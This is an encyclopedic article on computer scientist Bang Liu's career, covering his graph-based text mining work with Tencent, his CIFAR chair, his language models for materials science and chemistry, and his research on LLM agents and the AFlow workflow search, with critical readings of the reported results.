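# Bang Liu: career and research from the University of Alberta to Mila and the Université de Montréal

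## Education and text mining systems built with Tencent, 2009–2020

Bang Liu (刘邦, born 1993) is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He now works mostly on AI agents and is the first author of *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (2025), a long survey that also covers their safety. Earlier, he worked on mining news articles and search logs for the Chinese internet company Tencent.

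A few terms recur in Liu's work. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that gets machines to read, analyse and produce human language. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Liu uses graphs to record how words, sentences or documents connect, and he worked mainly with them until 2020. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that updates each node of a graph with information from the nodes linked to it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that can follow instructions and write text or code. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM pursues a goal over several steps by observing, deciding and using tools.

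### Degrees and thesis

According to Liu's homepage, *Bang Liu*, he studied in the Department of Electronic Engineering and Information Science at the University of Science and Technology of China from 2009 to 2013, earning a bachelor's degree in engineering. He then completed a master's degree in 2015 and a PhD in January 2020 at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, both in electrical and computer engineering. Mila's *Bang Liu* profile lists the same three degrees and years.

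His main collaborator in Edmonton was Di Niu, a professor in the same department. Niu's University of Alberta page, *Di Niu*, lists Tencent first among the industrial partners he and his graduate students work with. Liu and Niu first wrote together about network delays and house prices, in papers from 2015 and 2016 listed under *Bang Liu 0003* in the computer science bibliography dblp. They published their first paper on text in 2017, with two co-authors from Tencent.

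The University of Alberta gave Liu a doctoral recruitment scholarship in 2016, the J. Gordin Kaplan prize for graduate students in 2019 and the George Walker prize for the best thesis in 2020, according to CIFAR's *Bang Liu* page. (CIFAR is the Canadian research organisation that funds his current chair.) The page also lists an Alberta Innovates graduate scholarship from 2017.

In his prize-winning thesis, *Natural Language Processing and Text Mining with Graph-Structured Representations*, Liu argues that the two usual ways of representing text on a computer fail to express its structure, by which he means the connections between its words, sentences and entities. The older method treats a text as a bag of words. It counts each word and ignores the order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" come out identical. The newer method replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers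 learned by a neural network, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Liu argues that a graph can keep the connections within a text while a neural network does the learning.

This is too strong as a general claim, since many neural networks process word vectors in order and so recover some structure. It is more convincing for long documents, where the relevant connections may span many sentences. His work on matching news articles tests that narrower claim.

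### Matching two news articles

When several outlets report the same event, a news app needs to recognise the reports as duplicates and show only one. Liu, Niu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Matching Article Pairs with Graphical Decomposition and Convolutions* (2018). Their method divides two articles into pieces by subject, compares the pieces, and combines the comparisons. They published the final version of the paper at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

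Take two invented news items:

- Item A: "A ferry ran aground on Monday. The coastguard took eleven crew off the ferry. Mayor Roldan closed the harbour."
- Item B: "Mayor Roldan kept the harbour shut on Monday night. The coastguard reached the stranded ferry and brought eleven sailors ashore."

The program first extracts keywords, here "ferry", "coastguard", "Roldan" and "harbour", and links any two that occur in the same sentence. This gives two clusters, "ferry" with "coastguard" and "Roldan" with "harbour". Each cluster becomes a node, which Liu and his co-authors call a concept. The program then assigns each sentence to the concept it most resembles. The first two sentences of A and the second of B go to the ferry concept, and the last sentence of A and the first of B go to the harbour concept. The opposite order of events in the two items then no longer matters.

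Next comes a comparison inside each concept. One set of measures counts shared words in five different ways. The simplest of them, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that both sides share by the number that appear on either side. Leaving out small words such as "the" and "on", the harbour sentences share three words out of eight (0.375) and the ferry sentences three out of thirteen (0.23). A second comparison uses a neural network, which turns the sentences from each article into vectors $c_A$ and $c_B$ and records both their difference and their product, element by element:

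$$m_{AB} = \left(|c_A - c_B|,\; c_A \circ c_B\right)$$

The program also draws a weighted link between concepts whose sentences share vocabulary. In the example both concepts contain the word "Monday", so a link joins them. A GCN then passes information along the links, one layer at a time:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per concept. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ holds the link weights, plus a link from each concept to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ rescales them so that well-connected concepts do not dominate the rest. $W^{(l)}$ contains the network's learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After one layer, the row for the harbour includes some of the evidence about the ferry. Finally, the program averages the rows and passes the result to a classifier, which outputs yes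 or no.

To train and test the method, Liu and colleagues built two datasets of Chinese news, which professional editors labelled. One contains 29,063 pairs of articles and records whether both report the same event. The other contains 33,503 pairs and records whether both belong to the same story, meaning a series of connected events. A report that Mayor Roldan had reopened the harbour on Friday would belong to the same story as items A and B but to a different event. To make the task harder, the pairs that do not match also share keywords. The results below are percentages of pairs classified correctly.

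| Method | Same event | Same story |
|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid (a neural network for matching short texts) | 66.36 | 62.52 |
| BM25 (a standard word-matching formula) | 69.63 | 67.77 |
| BERT (a large pre-trained language model), fine-tuned | 81.30 | 86.64 |
| Concept graph, word measures, no GCN | 72.58 | 75.16 |
| Concept graph, word measures, GCN | 83.35 | 87.12 |
| Concept graph, neural comparison, no GCN | 74.47 | 75.32 |
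| Concept graph, neural comparison, GCN | 74.58 | 78.91 |
| Concept graph, both comparisons, GCN | 84.64 | 89.77 |

The full method beat BERT by about three points on each dataset. Its largest version without BERT has about 34,000 parameters, compared with at least 110 million in BERT. BERT probably scored lower partly because the standard version accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average article has 734 words.

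The lower rows are more informative about the thesis, and their results are more mixed than its central claim. The same five word measures, applied to whole articles without any graph, reached 71.05% on the same-event task. Splitting the articles by concept added only a point and a half, and the GCN then added almost eleven. With the neural comparison, splitting brought a large gain over the older neural networks, while the GCN added about a tenth of a point on events. Structure did help, but which part of it helped depended on what the program measured at each node. Clustering keywords into concepts, as in the ferry example, was slightly less accurate than using each keyword as its own node, but it cut the running time by up to 55%.

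### Story Forest

Besides matching pairs, a news app has to sort a whole day's articles without knowing in advance how many events there are. Liu had already worked on this problem with Tencent. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2018) described a first system in *Growing Story Forest Online from Massive Breaking News*. They had presented it at a conference in November 2017, and a joint fund of Tencent and the China Computer Federation paid for it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) gave a fuller account in *Story Forest*.

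The system sorts articles in two layers. In the first, it builds a graph of keywords, linking two words when they often appear in the same articles. It then finds links that many of the shortest paths across the graph pass through, and deletes them one by one until the graph splits into tightly connected groups. Each group represents a topic, such as an election, and the system assigns each article to the topic it most resembles.

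Each topic still contains many events, so the second layer uses articles as nodes. The team trained a classifier on 5,000 labelled pairs of articles to predict whether both report the same event. The system applies it to each pair within a topic and links the predicted matches. Deleting bridges from this second graph leaves one group of articles per event. Because the system compares articles only within a topic, it avoids comparing every article with every other.

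The events then go into trees, one for each story. A new event first finds its tree through shared keywords. If it repeats an event already there, the two merge. Otherwise the system scores each earlier event $E_j$ as a possible parent of the new event $E$:

$$\text{strength}(E_j, E) = \text{compatibility} \times \text{coherence} \times \text{time penalty}$$

Compatibility measures the similarity in wording between the two events. Coherence averages that similarity along the whole branch to keep it on one theme. The time penalty lowers the score as the time between the events grows. The new event attaches to the parent with the highest score, or directly to the root if no score is high enough. Older parts of the tree stay as they are, so returning readers find the same story with new branches.

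To test the sorting method, the team collected 60 GB of Chinese news from October to December 2016, and Tencent's editors and product managers labelled 11,748 articles with their true events. On these articles the method scored 0.972 out of 1 on the V-measure, which is higher when each group contains articles about only one event and all the articles about an event are in the same group. The best competing method scored 0.966 and had to be given the correct number of events beforehand.

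That headline score is weaker evidence than it looks, because most events in the dataset have a single article. The published counts imply that a program that put every article in its own group would also score about 0.97. The harder subsets are more informative. On events with at least four articles, Story Forest scored 0.798, while the rival, again given the correct number of events, scored 0.834. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the rival's lead but reply that real news looks like the full dataset and that nobody knows the number of events in advance. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how well the system handles big stories, where readers would most want to use it.

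In the 2017 study, ten reviewers compared five ways of arranging the same stories without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 82.8% of Story Forest's links correct, compared with 73.7% for a flat list and 32.9% for an unrestricted graph. They also rated Story Forest's arrangement best, or equal best, for 187 of 221 stories. But 131 of its 221 "trees" were flat lists or simple timelines, and Liu and colleagues concluded that breaking news stories often don't need complex graphs.

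### ConcepT and GIANT

To recommend articles, an app must work out what each reader wants as well as sort the articles. Someone who reads about a Honda Civic may care about economy cars in general, even if the article never uses that phrase. To make that connection, a program needs an ontology, a network of concepts, topics and entities with labelled relations between them. Existing ontologies drew largely on Wikipedia and other formal web pages. Liu and his Tencent colleagues thought these missed how people talk, so they used search logs instead.

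*A User-Centered Concept Mining System for Query and Document Understanding at Tencent* (Liu, Guo et al., 2019) describes the first such system, ConcepT. It starts with a few hand-written patterns, such as "Top 10 …", which extracts "gaming phones" from a search for the top ten gaming phones. The system then finds other searches that contain "gaming phones", such as one for those with the best performance, and derives new patterns from them to find more concepts. A second technique compares each search with the titles that people clicked afterwards. A search for "Hong Kong zombie movie" may lead to a title containing "Hong Kong zombie comedy movie", a more specific concept. The two techniques supply training examples for a model that labels concept words in new searches, and a final classifier discards concepts too narrow to be useful.

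On a test set drawn from 10,000 labelled searches, ConcepT found the exact phrase that human labellers had chosen 81% of the time. TextRank, a standard keyword method designed for longer documents, did so 19% of the time. The team also tested the concepts for three days on live users of QQ Browser, Tencent's mobile browser, in groups of 800,000. They reported a gain of 6.01% in "impression efficiency", which they define as pages clicked divided by the number of users who received matching pages. However, the same table shows a rise of 0.38% in pages clicked and 0.06% in the number of those users, which works out to a gain of about 0.3%. The experiment may well have shown a real improvement, but the 6% figure does not follow from the published definition.

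*GIANT* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from concepts to events and topics. The system starts from the click graph, which links each search to the pages that people opened from it. A random walk along these links, which favours frequent clicks, gathers related searches and titles into a cluster. The system then turns each cluster into a small graph of words, linking those that are adjacent or grammatically dependent on each other. A GCN variant that distinguishes link types classifies each word as inside or outside the key phrase.

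GIANT then orders the chosen words by treating them as cities in a travelling salesman problem and looking for the shortest route that visits each one once. From a search for Hayao Miyazaki's animated films and several differently worded titles, it recovers the phrase "Hayao Miyazaki animated film", even when other words come between these in a title.

This method matched the labelled concept exactly in 78% of cases and the labelled event in 52%, compared with 72% and 47% for the best alternatives. By 2020 the ontology had about 2.5 million nodes, including 460,652 concepts and 86,253 events. Three Tencent managers checked its links and judged them to be at least 95% accurate.

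Liu and colleagues then measured the ontology's effect on news recommendations in QQ Browser from mid-July to mid-August 2019. Adding concept, event and topic tags to the older category and entity tags raised the average click-through rate from 12.47% to 13.02%. Topic tags had the highest rate, at 16.18%. Concept tags, the focus of the earlier system, had a rate of 11.82%, below the 12.93% for entity tags. The team defends concept tags by saying that, in its experience, they make recommendations more varied, but it gives no figures to support this.

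The click-through rates were measured, but the audience figures are statements by Liu and his co-authors, many of whom worked at Tencent. They put QQ Browser's audience at more than 110 million people a day. The GIANT paper adds Mobile QQ and WeChat to reach more than a billion, and the abstract of *Natural Language Processing and Text Mining with Graph-Structured Representations* refers to "billions of users". These figures describe the apps' total audience, so fewer people must have seen a recommendation that depended on Liu's methods.

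### Generating questions

The last part of the thesis is about programs that write text rather than read it. Programs that answer questions need many examples to learn from, and having people write them is slow and expensive. Generating the examples automatically is difficult because one sentence allows many good questions, so a program given only the sentence and the answer has too little information to choose among them.

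Liu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Asking Questions the Human Way*, narrow the choice of question by first fixing the answer, a clue (a piece of the sentence that the question will repeat or rephrase) and a style, such as "who" or "which". One of their examples is a sentence about a fight scene in the film *Obsessed* that won an MTV award. With the award as the answer, the film as the clue and "which" as the style, the system generates "A fight scene from the movie, Obsessed, won which award?" With the characters in the scene as the clue, it generates a differently worded question about the same award. The system picks an answer from the sentence, then a style that suits the answer, then a clue, and then writes the question. The probability of a given question and answer is therefore a product of four factors, one for each step, summed over every possible pairing of clue and style.

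The system estimates the first three factors from SQuAD, a collection of human-written questions about Wikipedia passages. The estimates reflect, for instance, that a person's name seldom answers a "when" question. From each sentence the system samples five answers, two styles for each answer and two clues for each style, which makes twenty questions. A filter then keeps a question only if one model classifies the question and answer as fitting the passage and a second model, given the question, finds nearly the same answer.

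The team trained one network from scratch to generate questions and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to do the same. From roughly a million sentences in 10,000 prominent Wikipedia articles, the first model produced 1.33 million question-answer pairs and the second produced 1.45 million.

On BLEU-4, which counts overlaps with a human-written question, the network trained from scratch scored 22.05 and the best earlier system 18.65. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the new method uses the human-written question to find a clue, which gives the model a hint about the wording it is scored on. GPT-2 had a lower BLEU-4 score than the network trained from scratch, at 18.87, but ten graduate students judged 74.5% of its questions well formed, compared with 40% of the network's and 89% of the human-written ones.

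Liu and colleagues then used the generated pairs for their intended purpose, training a program to answer questions. The program gave exactly the right answer 86.7% of the time when trained on SQuAD alone, and 74.5% of the time when trained on an equal number of pairs generated by GPT-2. Adding generated pairs to SQuAD lowered accuracy slightly, to about 86%. The team thought this was because the generated data contained errors and the program could already answer many of the new questions. They suggested that the method would be more useful in fields with few human-written questions, but did not test it there.

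## Professor in Montréal: posts, industry partners and AI for materials science, 2020–2026

Liu moved to Montréal a few months after finishing his doctorate. According to his homepage, he became an assistant professor in the Université de Montréal's department of computer science and operations research (DIRO) in August 2020 and an associate professor in June 2025. Mila's English profile still lists him as an assistant professor, but the heading of the French version gives his title as "professeur agrégé" (associate professor).

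Within the university, he belongs to RALI, an applied computational linguistics laboratory, and to Institut Courtois. He is also an associate member of Mila, which connects him to machine learning researchers at other Montréal universities. In May 2024 he became a researcher at IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium, and visited research institutes in Seoul with its delegation.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

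In December 2021 CIFAR named Liu and four other Mila researchers Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The chair is a research funding award, not a separate university post, and CIFAR says it is meant to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. According to Brooks's *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2025), each holder receives five years of dedicated funding and works with one of three national institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Liam Paull, a roboticist at Liu's university who also holds a chair, says in Brooks's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) that the unrestricted funds let his group explore a wide range of ideas.

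*Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the $24 million came with 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about $570,000 per chair, though individual awards may differ.

It is unclear what will happen to Liu's chair after its first term. CIFAR dates the term from 2021 and still listed him among its chairs in July 2026. The five Mila renewals that Davidson reported in May 2026 included three of the four researchers named alongside Liu in 2021, but not Liu himself. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) and McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* cover a later round of six new chairs, and neither mentions him.

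Mila's profile of him doesn't settle whether he still holds the chair. The biography has kept the title throughout, but the heading included it in September 2025, omitted it in March 2026, included it in a French copy from June 2026 and omitted it again in November 2026. These changes make the heading weak evidence either way, and none of these sources reports that the chair has ended.

### Awards and funding

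Liu received his faculty's 2022 medal for excellence in research. A paper he co-wrote on conversational search was one of 16 nominated for best paper at the 2023 Web Conference, out of about 1,900 submissions. In 2024 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai gave him a Yunfan Award in the "rising star" category, which went to 15 people worldwide.

When he received the chair, materials science was not yet among his published interests. ActuIA, a French AI news site, described his research in natural language processing, data mining and learning from several kinds of data, with applications in social media, health and animation. The first materials grant came eight months later. Liu's homepage lists these awards with an industrial connection:

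| Date | Source | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Intel–Mila collaboration grant | Materials discovery |
| August 2022 | Mitacs grant, with Thales Canada | None given |
| August 2022 | Mitacs grant, with GoodLabs Studio | None given |
| October 2022 | Mila internal funding for industry-sponsored academic labs | Materials discovery |
| May 2024 | Samsung–Mila collaboration grant | Materials discovery |

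Mitacs is a Canadian non-profit that funds research projects between universities and companies. Thales Canada belongs to a French defence and aerospace group, and GoodLabs Studio is a software company. Liu does not give the amount of any of the five awards. He also received a grant for new professors from Quebec's public research fund for nature and technologies in June 2022.

Liu and Entao Yang, who works for the industrial gas company Air Liquide, are both corresponding authors on a 2026 chemistry paper. Liu has also written papers on agents with the developers of MetaGPT, an open-source agent framework. Co-authorship alone does not show that Air Liquide or the MetaGPT developers paid for the research.

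### Teaching a language model materials science

Materials scientists study how a substance's composition and structure determine its properties, and much of what they know is recorded in papers. Liu's first work in the field applied NLP to the text of those papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the first paper from this work in May 2023, and *HoneyBee* followed in October.

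To adapt a general LLM to a specialist field, researchers usually fine-tune it on instructions, meaning tasks paired with good answers. As with the question-answer pairs in Liu's thesis, generating them automatically saves money but introduces errors, which the model then learns. Song, Miret and colleagues (2023), in *HoneyBee*, with Liu as the last of the four authors, address this with a method called MatSci-Instruct. It divides the work among three components:

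1. The Instructor generates tasks and answers about materials science.
2. The Verifier checks them before the model trains on them.
3. The Evaluator supplies feedback, which the method uses to refine poor instructions for the next round.

Suppose the Instructor asks which metal in lithium cobalt oxide has the heavier atoms and gives lithium as the answer. The Verifier should catch this error, since a cobalt atom weighs more than eight times as much as a lithium atom. Another question might have a correct answer but be too easy for the model to learn anything from. The Evaluator's feedback is meant to make such weak material more useful.

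The resulting model, HoneyBee, outperformed LLaMa and Alpaca, two general LLMs of the time, on a variety of materials science language tasks. It also outperformed MatBERT and MatSciBERT, smaller models trained on materials science text. To the team's knowledge, HoneyBee was the first language model with billions of parameters to specialise in materials science.

The ranking is now only of historical interest, since general models have improved enormously since 2023. HoneyBee's improvement with each round of MatSci-Instruct is a more useful result. It compares the model with its own earlier versions, which makes it better evidence about the method than a win over LLaMa, although further training alone might account for part of the gain.

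As the next step, Song and colleagues proposed giving these models external knowledge, such as established scientific facts. A fine-tuned model has to produce a melting point from its parameters, and a reader can't easily tell whether the value came from the training data or was made up. Much of Liu's later work on materials and chemistry connects the model to something outside it.

### From answering questions to designing materials

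*MatExpert: Decomposing Materials Discovery By Mimicking Human Experts* presents a system that generates new materials by dividing the search into stages modelled on how a human expert works. The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper in January 2025. Liu again worked with Santiago Miret, his co-author on *HoneyBee*.

*Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents*, which Mila's French profile lists with Teruyasu Mizoguchi as a co-author, describes MatAgent, a system that uses an LLM to choose which crystalline material to explore. A diffusion model, which works by removing noise, estimates the crystal's structure, and a third model predicts its properties. The LLM then uses the result to select the next candidate. It can also draw on the periodic table, a materials knowledge base and a memory of earlier attempts.

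A user might want a material with a particular band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can conduct electricity. If the first candidate's predicted gap is too small, the LLM can look up related compounds, change an element and send the new composition through the same two models. The reasoning is in words, so a chemist can read why the system made each change. Mizoguchi, Liu and their co-author report that most of the proposed compositions were chemically valid and that many were new. However, a model only predicts the properties, so a laboratory would have to make a material to confirm them.

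The same profile lists CAST, a different approach to designing molecules that uses no outside loop. CAST computes a vector for the desired properties and adds it to the LLM's internal representation while the model writes out a molecule as a string of characters. This steers the output without retraining the LLM. CAST outperformed existing methods on several datasets, including on requests for combinations of properties unlike those in the training data.

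### One trained policy against tree search

In chemistry, the outside help is often software. To find the weight of half a mole of aspirin, for example, a program with suitable tools would first look up aspirin's structure, then pass it to a calculator that returns a molar mass of about 180 grams per mole, and finally halve that to get about 90 grams. Each later step depends on the one before, so a wrong structure would make the results that follow wrong too.

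The leading system for such problems, CheMatAgent, uses four models. One selects tools and another fills in their parameters, and together they explore a tree of possible calls. The other two are critics: one evaluates individual steps and the other evaluates final answers. The search can recover from a bad choice by trying another branch, but larger trees require more computation.

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced all four with a single model, or "policy". In each of up to 16 turns, the model writes a short piece of reasoning, makes one tool call and reads the real result. Liu and his co-authors kept CheMatAgent's benchmark and tools so they could compare the two ways of training.

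Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates 1,394 correct chains of calls. In the second, reinforcement learning, it makes five attempts at each question and a program scores each attempt against the correct chain. The update depends on how an attempt compares with the other four:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. No critic model is needed because each score is compared with the group's average.

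The choice of score matters. If the program rewarded only recall, the share of the correct tools that the model called, the model could do well by calling every tool available. Several of the team's scoring formulas therefore use F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of calls that were correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that calls the three correct tools and three useless ones has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Other formulas also check the parameters of each call, or whether the final answer contains the values the tools returned.

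The team tested the method with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 questions that each need two to six calls. For Llama, the tree search column below shows the best result on each measure among four versions of CheMatAgent.

| Measure (%) | Qwen, tree search | Qwen, one policy | Llama, tree search | Llama, one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools chosen, F1 | 90.80 | 95.76 | 92.47 | 95.93 |
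| Parameters, precision | 89.32 | 88.35 | 95.12 | 89.50 |
| Values returned, F1 | 81.10 | 88.89 | 86.36 | 89.70 |
| Final answers accepted | 67.32 | 68.50 | 72.30 | 64.00 |

The single policy was clearly better at choosing tools and getting the right values from them. Dariani and colleagues report relative gains of 5.5% and 9.6% for Qwen and 3.7% and 3.9% for Llama, which come to between 3 and 8 percentage points.

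The paper's title overstates its results on final answers, which are what a chemist would care about. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. With Qwen, the new method leads by about two questions out of 200, too few to mean much. With Llama, it trails by more than eight points. Its tool results were better than the search's, so the loss probably occurs when the model turns correct values into a complete answer.

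It is also unclear how much of the success is due to reinforcement learning. The team found that the imitation stage contributed more than reinforcement learning alone, which mainly cut unnecessary calls but missed some necessary ones. A Llama-based version of CheMatAgent, with ordinary fine-tuning and no search, had already reached 92.65 for tool choice, slightly above the best tree search, so search may never have been needed for choosing tools. The stronger argument for the single policy is its efficiency, since it answers a question with one model in one continuous run.

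### How autonomous are these systems?

Discovering a material involves choosing what to look for, making it and measuring the result, and answering chemistry questions with software is a small part of that work. *A survey of agentic materials science and engineering* (2026) sets out a six-level scale for how much of the work an agent does unaided, from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, a fully autonomous scientific agent. The survey applies the scale separately to each kind of task, including finding information, predicting properties, running simulations, synthesis and characterisation (measuring what a sample is made of and how it behaves).

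Mila's directory lists the survey under Liu's name, but that alone is not conclusive. The directory also credits him with a study of human sperm stem cells that is almost certainly by a namesake, and dblp distinguishes several researchers called Bang Liu. The survey is much more plausibly his, since it is in his field and one of its authors, Yuyu Luo, has written several other papers with him.

The survey's main finding is that progress is uneven. It places many knowledge-centred tasks at an early stage, while agents that coordinate experiments and characterise samples are beginning to show higher-level behaviour. It also argues that mature autonomy depends on coordinating several tasks rather than perfecting any one of them.

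*Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, another survey in Mila's listing, also criticises how researchers measure progress, arguing that they should optimise the whole process, from choosing training data to running the experiment, for actual discoveries rather than scores on proxy benchmarks. By that standard, most of the results in Liu's materials and chemistry papers are proxies: HoneyBee's scores are for language tasks, MatAgent's properties are predictions, and the chemistry policy answers questions whose answers its designers already had.

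## Research on language model agents, 2023–2026

Liu's materials and chemistry agents were part of his group's wider move from models that read text to agents that take actions. In the earliest studies, people decided which parts an agent should have and how to connect them. By 2026, LLMs were making many of those decisions.

### Household tasks and murder mysteries

In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated which parts of an embodied agent, one that acts in a physical or simulated space, limit its performance. They used ALFRED, a simulated home in which an agent receives a household instruction and sees only the view from its own camera.

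OPEx stands for observer, planner and executor, all three of which are LLMs. The planner splits the instruction into subtasks, the observer describes in words what the agent has found, and the executor chooses from a library of skills, such as exploring the room or going to an object. Vision software builds a map from the camera images, and ordinary code turns each skill into movements.

The team then replaced or removed parts one at a time. In unfamiliar rooms, OPEx completed 35.9% of tasks. Better vision software raised this to 40.8%, and perfect information about distances and objects raised it to 59.4%. Removing the planner from the original system lowered the completion rate to 30.6%, while removing the observer raised it slightly, to 37.8%. Vision therefore mattered much more than the LLM-based planner or observer.

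Shi and colleagues also call movement a critical bottleneck, but their evidence is thinner. When they disabled three of the movement and mapping rules one at a time, the success rate changed by at most 1.5 points, and it rose in two of the three cases. In a text-only version of the home, which needs neither vision nor movement, OPEx succeeded in 73% of games, and in 84% when given human advice about how that world works.

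In *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied LLM agents playing Jubensha, a Chinese murder-mystery game. Each player gets a script containing what one character knows, and the players question each other before voting on who the murderer is. The team collected 1,115 of these games and had the agents play some of the text-only ones without human help.

Each agent has a memory that retrieves relevant parts of earlier conversations. Before answering a question, it looks through its script for details it has left out, then checks its draft against the script and rewrites it if too little of it is true.

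The team measured how much the agents learned from each other by asking them factual questions about four games. Agents without memory answered 30.5% of the questions about other characters correctly. Memory raised this to 40.2%, and all three additions together raised it to 49.8%, though GPT models both wrote the questions and graded the answers. The full version also identified the murderer most often.

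Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doubled or nearly tripled it on questions that required combining two scripts. In one example, a character hears a thump in a ventilation duct at 23:00, and another character is crawling through the duct at that time, according to her own script.

### How AFlow searches for a workflow

People designed the modules in both studies, and the OPEx observer shows that a sensible-looking module may add little. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) automated this part of the design. The paper, which has 14 authors including Liu, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

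AFlow uses search to produce agentic workflows, which are programs that specify which LLM calls to make, in what order and with what checks, to solve a kind of task. Each workflow is written as Python code, so it can include loops and conditions. The search changes only the prompts and the code, not the model or its settings. It can also use ready-made operators, such as one that writes and runs a program and one that picks the most consistent of several answers.

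There are far too many possible workflows to try them all. AFlow therefore uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of attempts and returns more often to the promising ones. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow. The search repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds:

1. It selects an existing workflow to improve.
2. An LLM reads that workflow, the record of earlier changes to it and examples of its errors, then makes one change.
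3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems and averages the scores.
4. It records the change and its effect with the original workflow, so the LLM will see what helped and what failed if the search returns there.

For the first step, AFlow considers the best few workflows so far and the initial one. It selects workflow $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}}$$

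Here $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is a candidate's score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The team sets $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4.

In the published log for MATH, a set of competition problems, the initial workflow asked the LLM each problem once and scored 48.7% on the validation problems. In round 2, the optimising LLM added the operator that writes and runs a program, and the score rose to 52.4%. If a problem asked how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7, for example, an LLM asked once may miscount, but the program would return 128. In round 3, the optimising LLM added a choice among several solutions, and the score reached 52.8%.

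The paper doesn't specify whether the scores enter the formula as percentages or fractions. With percentages, the next selection has about a 45% chance of picking the round 3 workflow, 40% for round 2 and 14% for the initial one. With fractions such as 0.528, all three chances would be about a third, and the search would barely favour the better workflows.

In round 5, AFlow modified the round 3 workflow by adding a detailed step-by-step solution to the choices, and the score reached 55.1%. In round 8, it returned to the initial workflow and tried choosing among several solutions without running a program. This version scored only 43.4%, and AFlow recorded it as a failure.

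Some of the improvement came from presenting answers in a form the scoring program would accept, as well as from solving the problems better. In round 2 the LLM also added an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, and Zhang and colleagues partly attribute round 8's low score to the lack of that instruction.

### AFlow's results and limits

The team tested AFlow on six benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini running the finished workflows. The strongest hand-designed method on average was self-consistency, which asks the model the same question five times and chooses the most common answer. The table gives scores as percentages.

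| Benchmark | One direct call | Self-consistency | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.3 |

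The 5.7% average gain reported in the paper's abstract is a relative improvement over self-consistency, equal to 4.3 percentage points. AFlow also beat ADAS, an earlier automated method, which averaged 67.2%. On HumanEval, AFlow's workflow scored higher than self-consistency at less than a third of the running cost, so more computation at run time doesn't explain the whole gain.

The abstract also reports that smaller models outperformed GPT-4o on specific tasks at 4.55% of its inference cost. The detailed figures, which are for HumanEval, support a slightly weaker claim. At that cost, the open model DeepSeek-V2.5 only matched a direct call to GPT-4o. It outperformed GPT-4o at 5.92% of the cost, and GPT-4o-mini did so at 8.05%, but the lead was about one problem out of 131.

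These percentages also exclude the cost of finding the workflow. Another team spent about $44 on a single AFlow search for its own task, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). At HumanEval prices, using DeepSeek instead of the larger model would recover that sum only after nearly 10,000 problems. The expense would be negligible for a company answering millions of similar questions, but someone with a few hundred would spend less by using the larger model.

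Newer models have overtaken every model in these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what a workflow adds today. Even in 2024, the best workflow depended on the model. A workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek scored 94.7% on HumanEval when run with DeepSeek but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini.

A more lasting limit is that the search needs a score for every attempt. Scoring is easy for an arithmetic problem with a known answer or a program with tests, but much harder for an essay or a business plan. Zhang and colleagues restrict their main experiments to tasks with numerical scoring, though in an appendix they try GPT-4o as a judge of open-ended writing.

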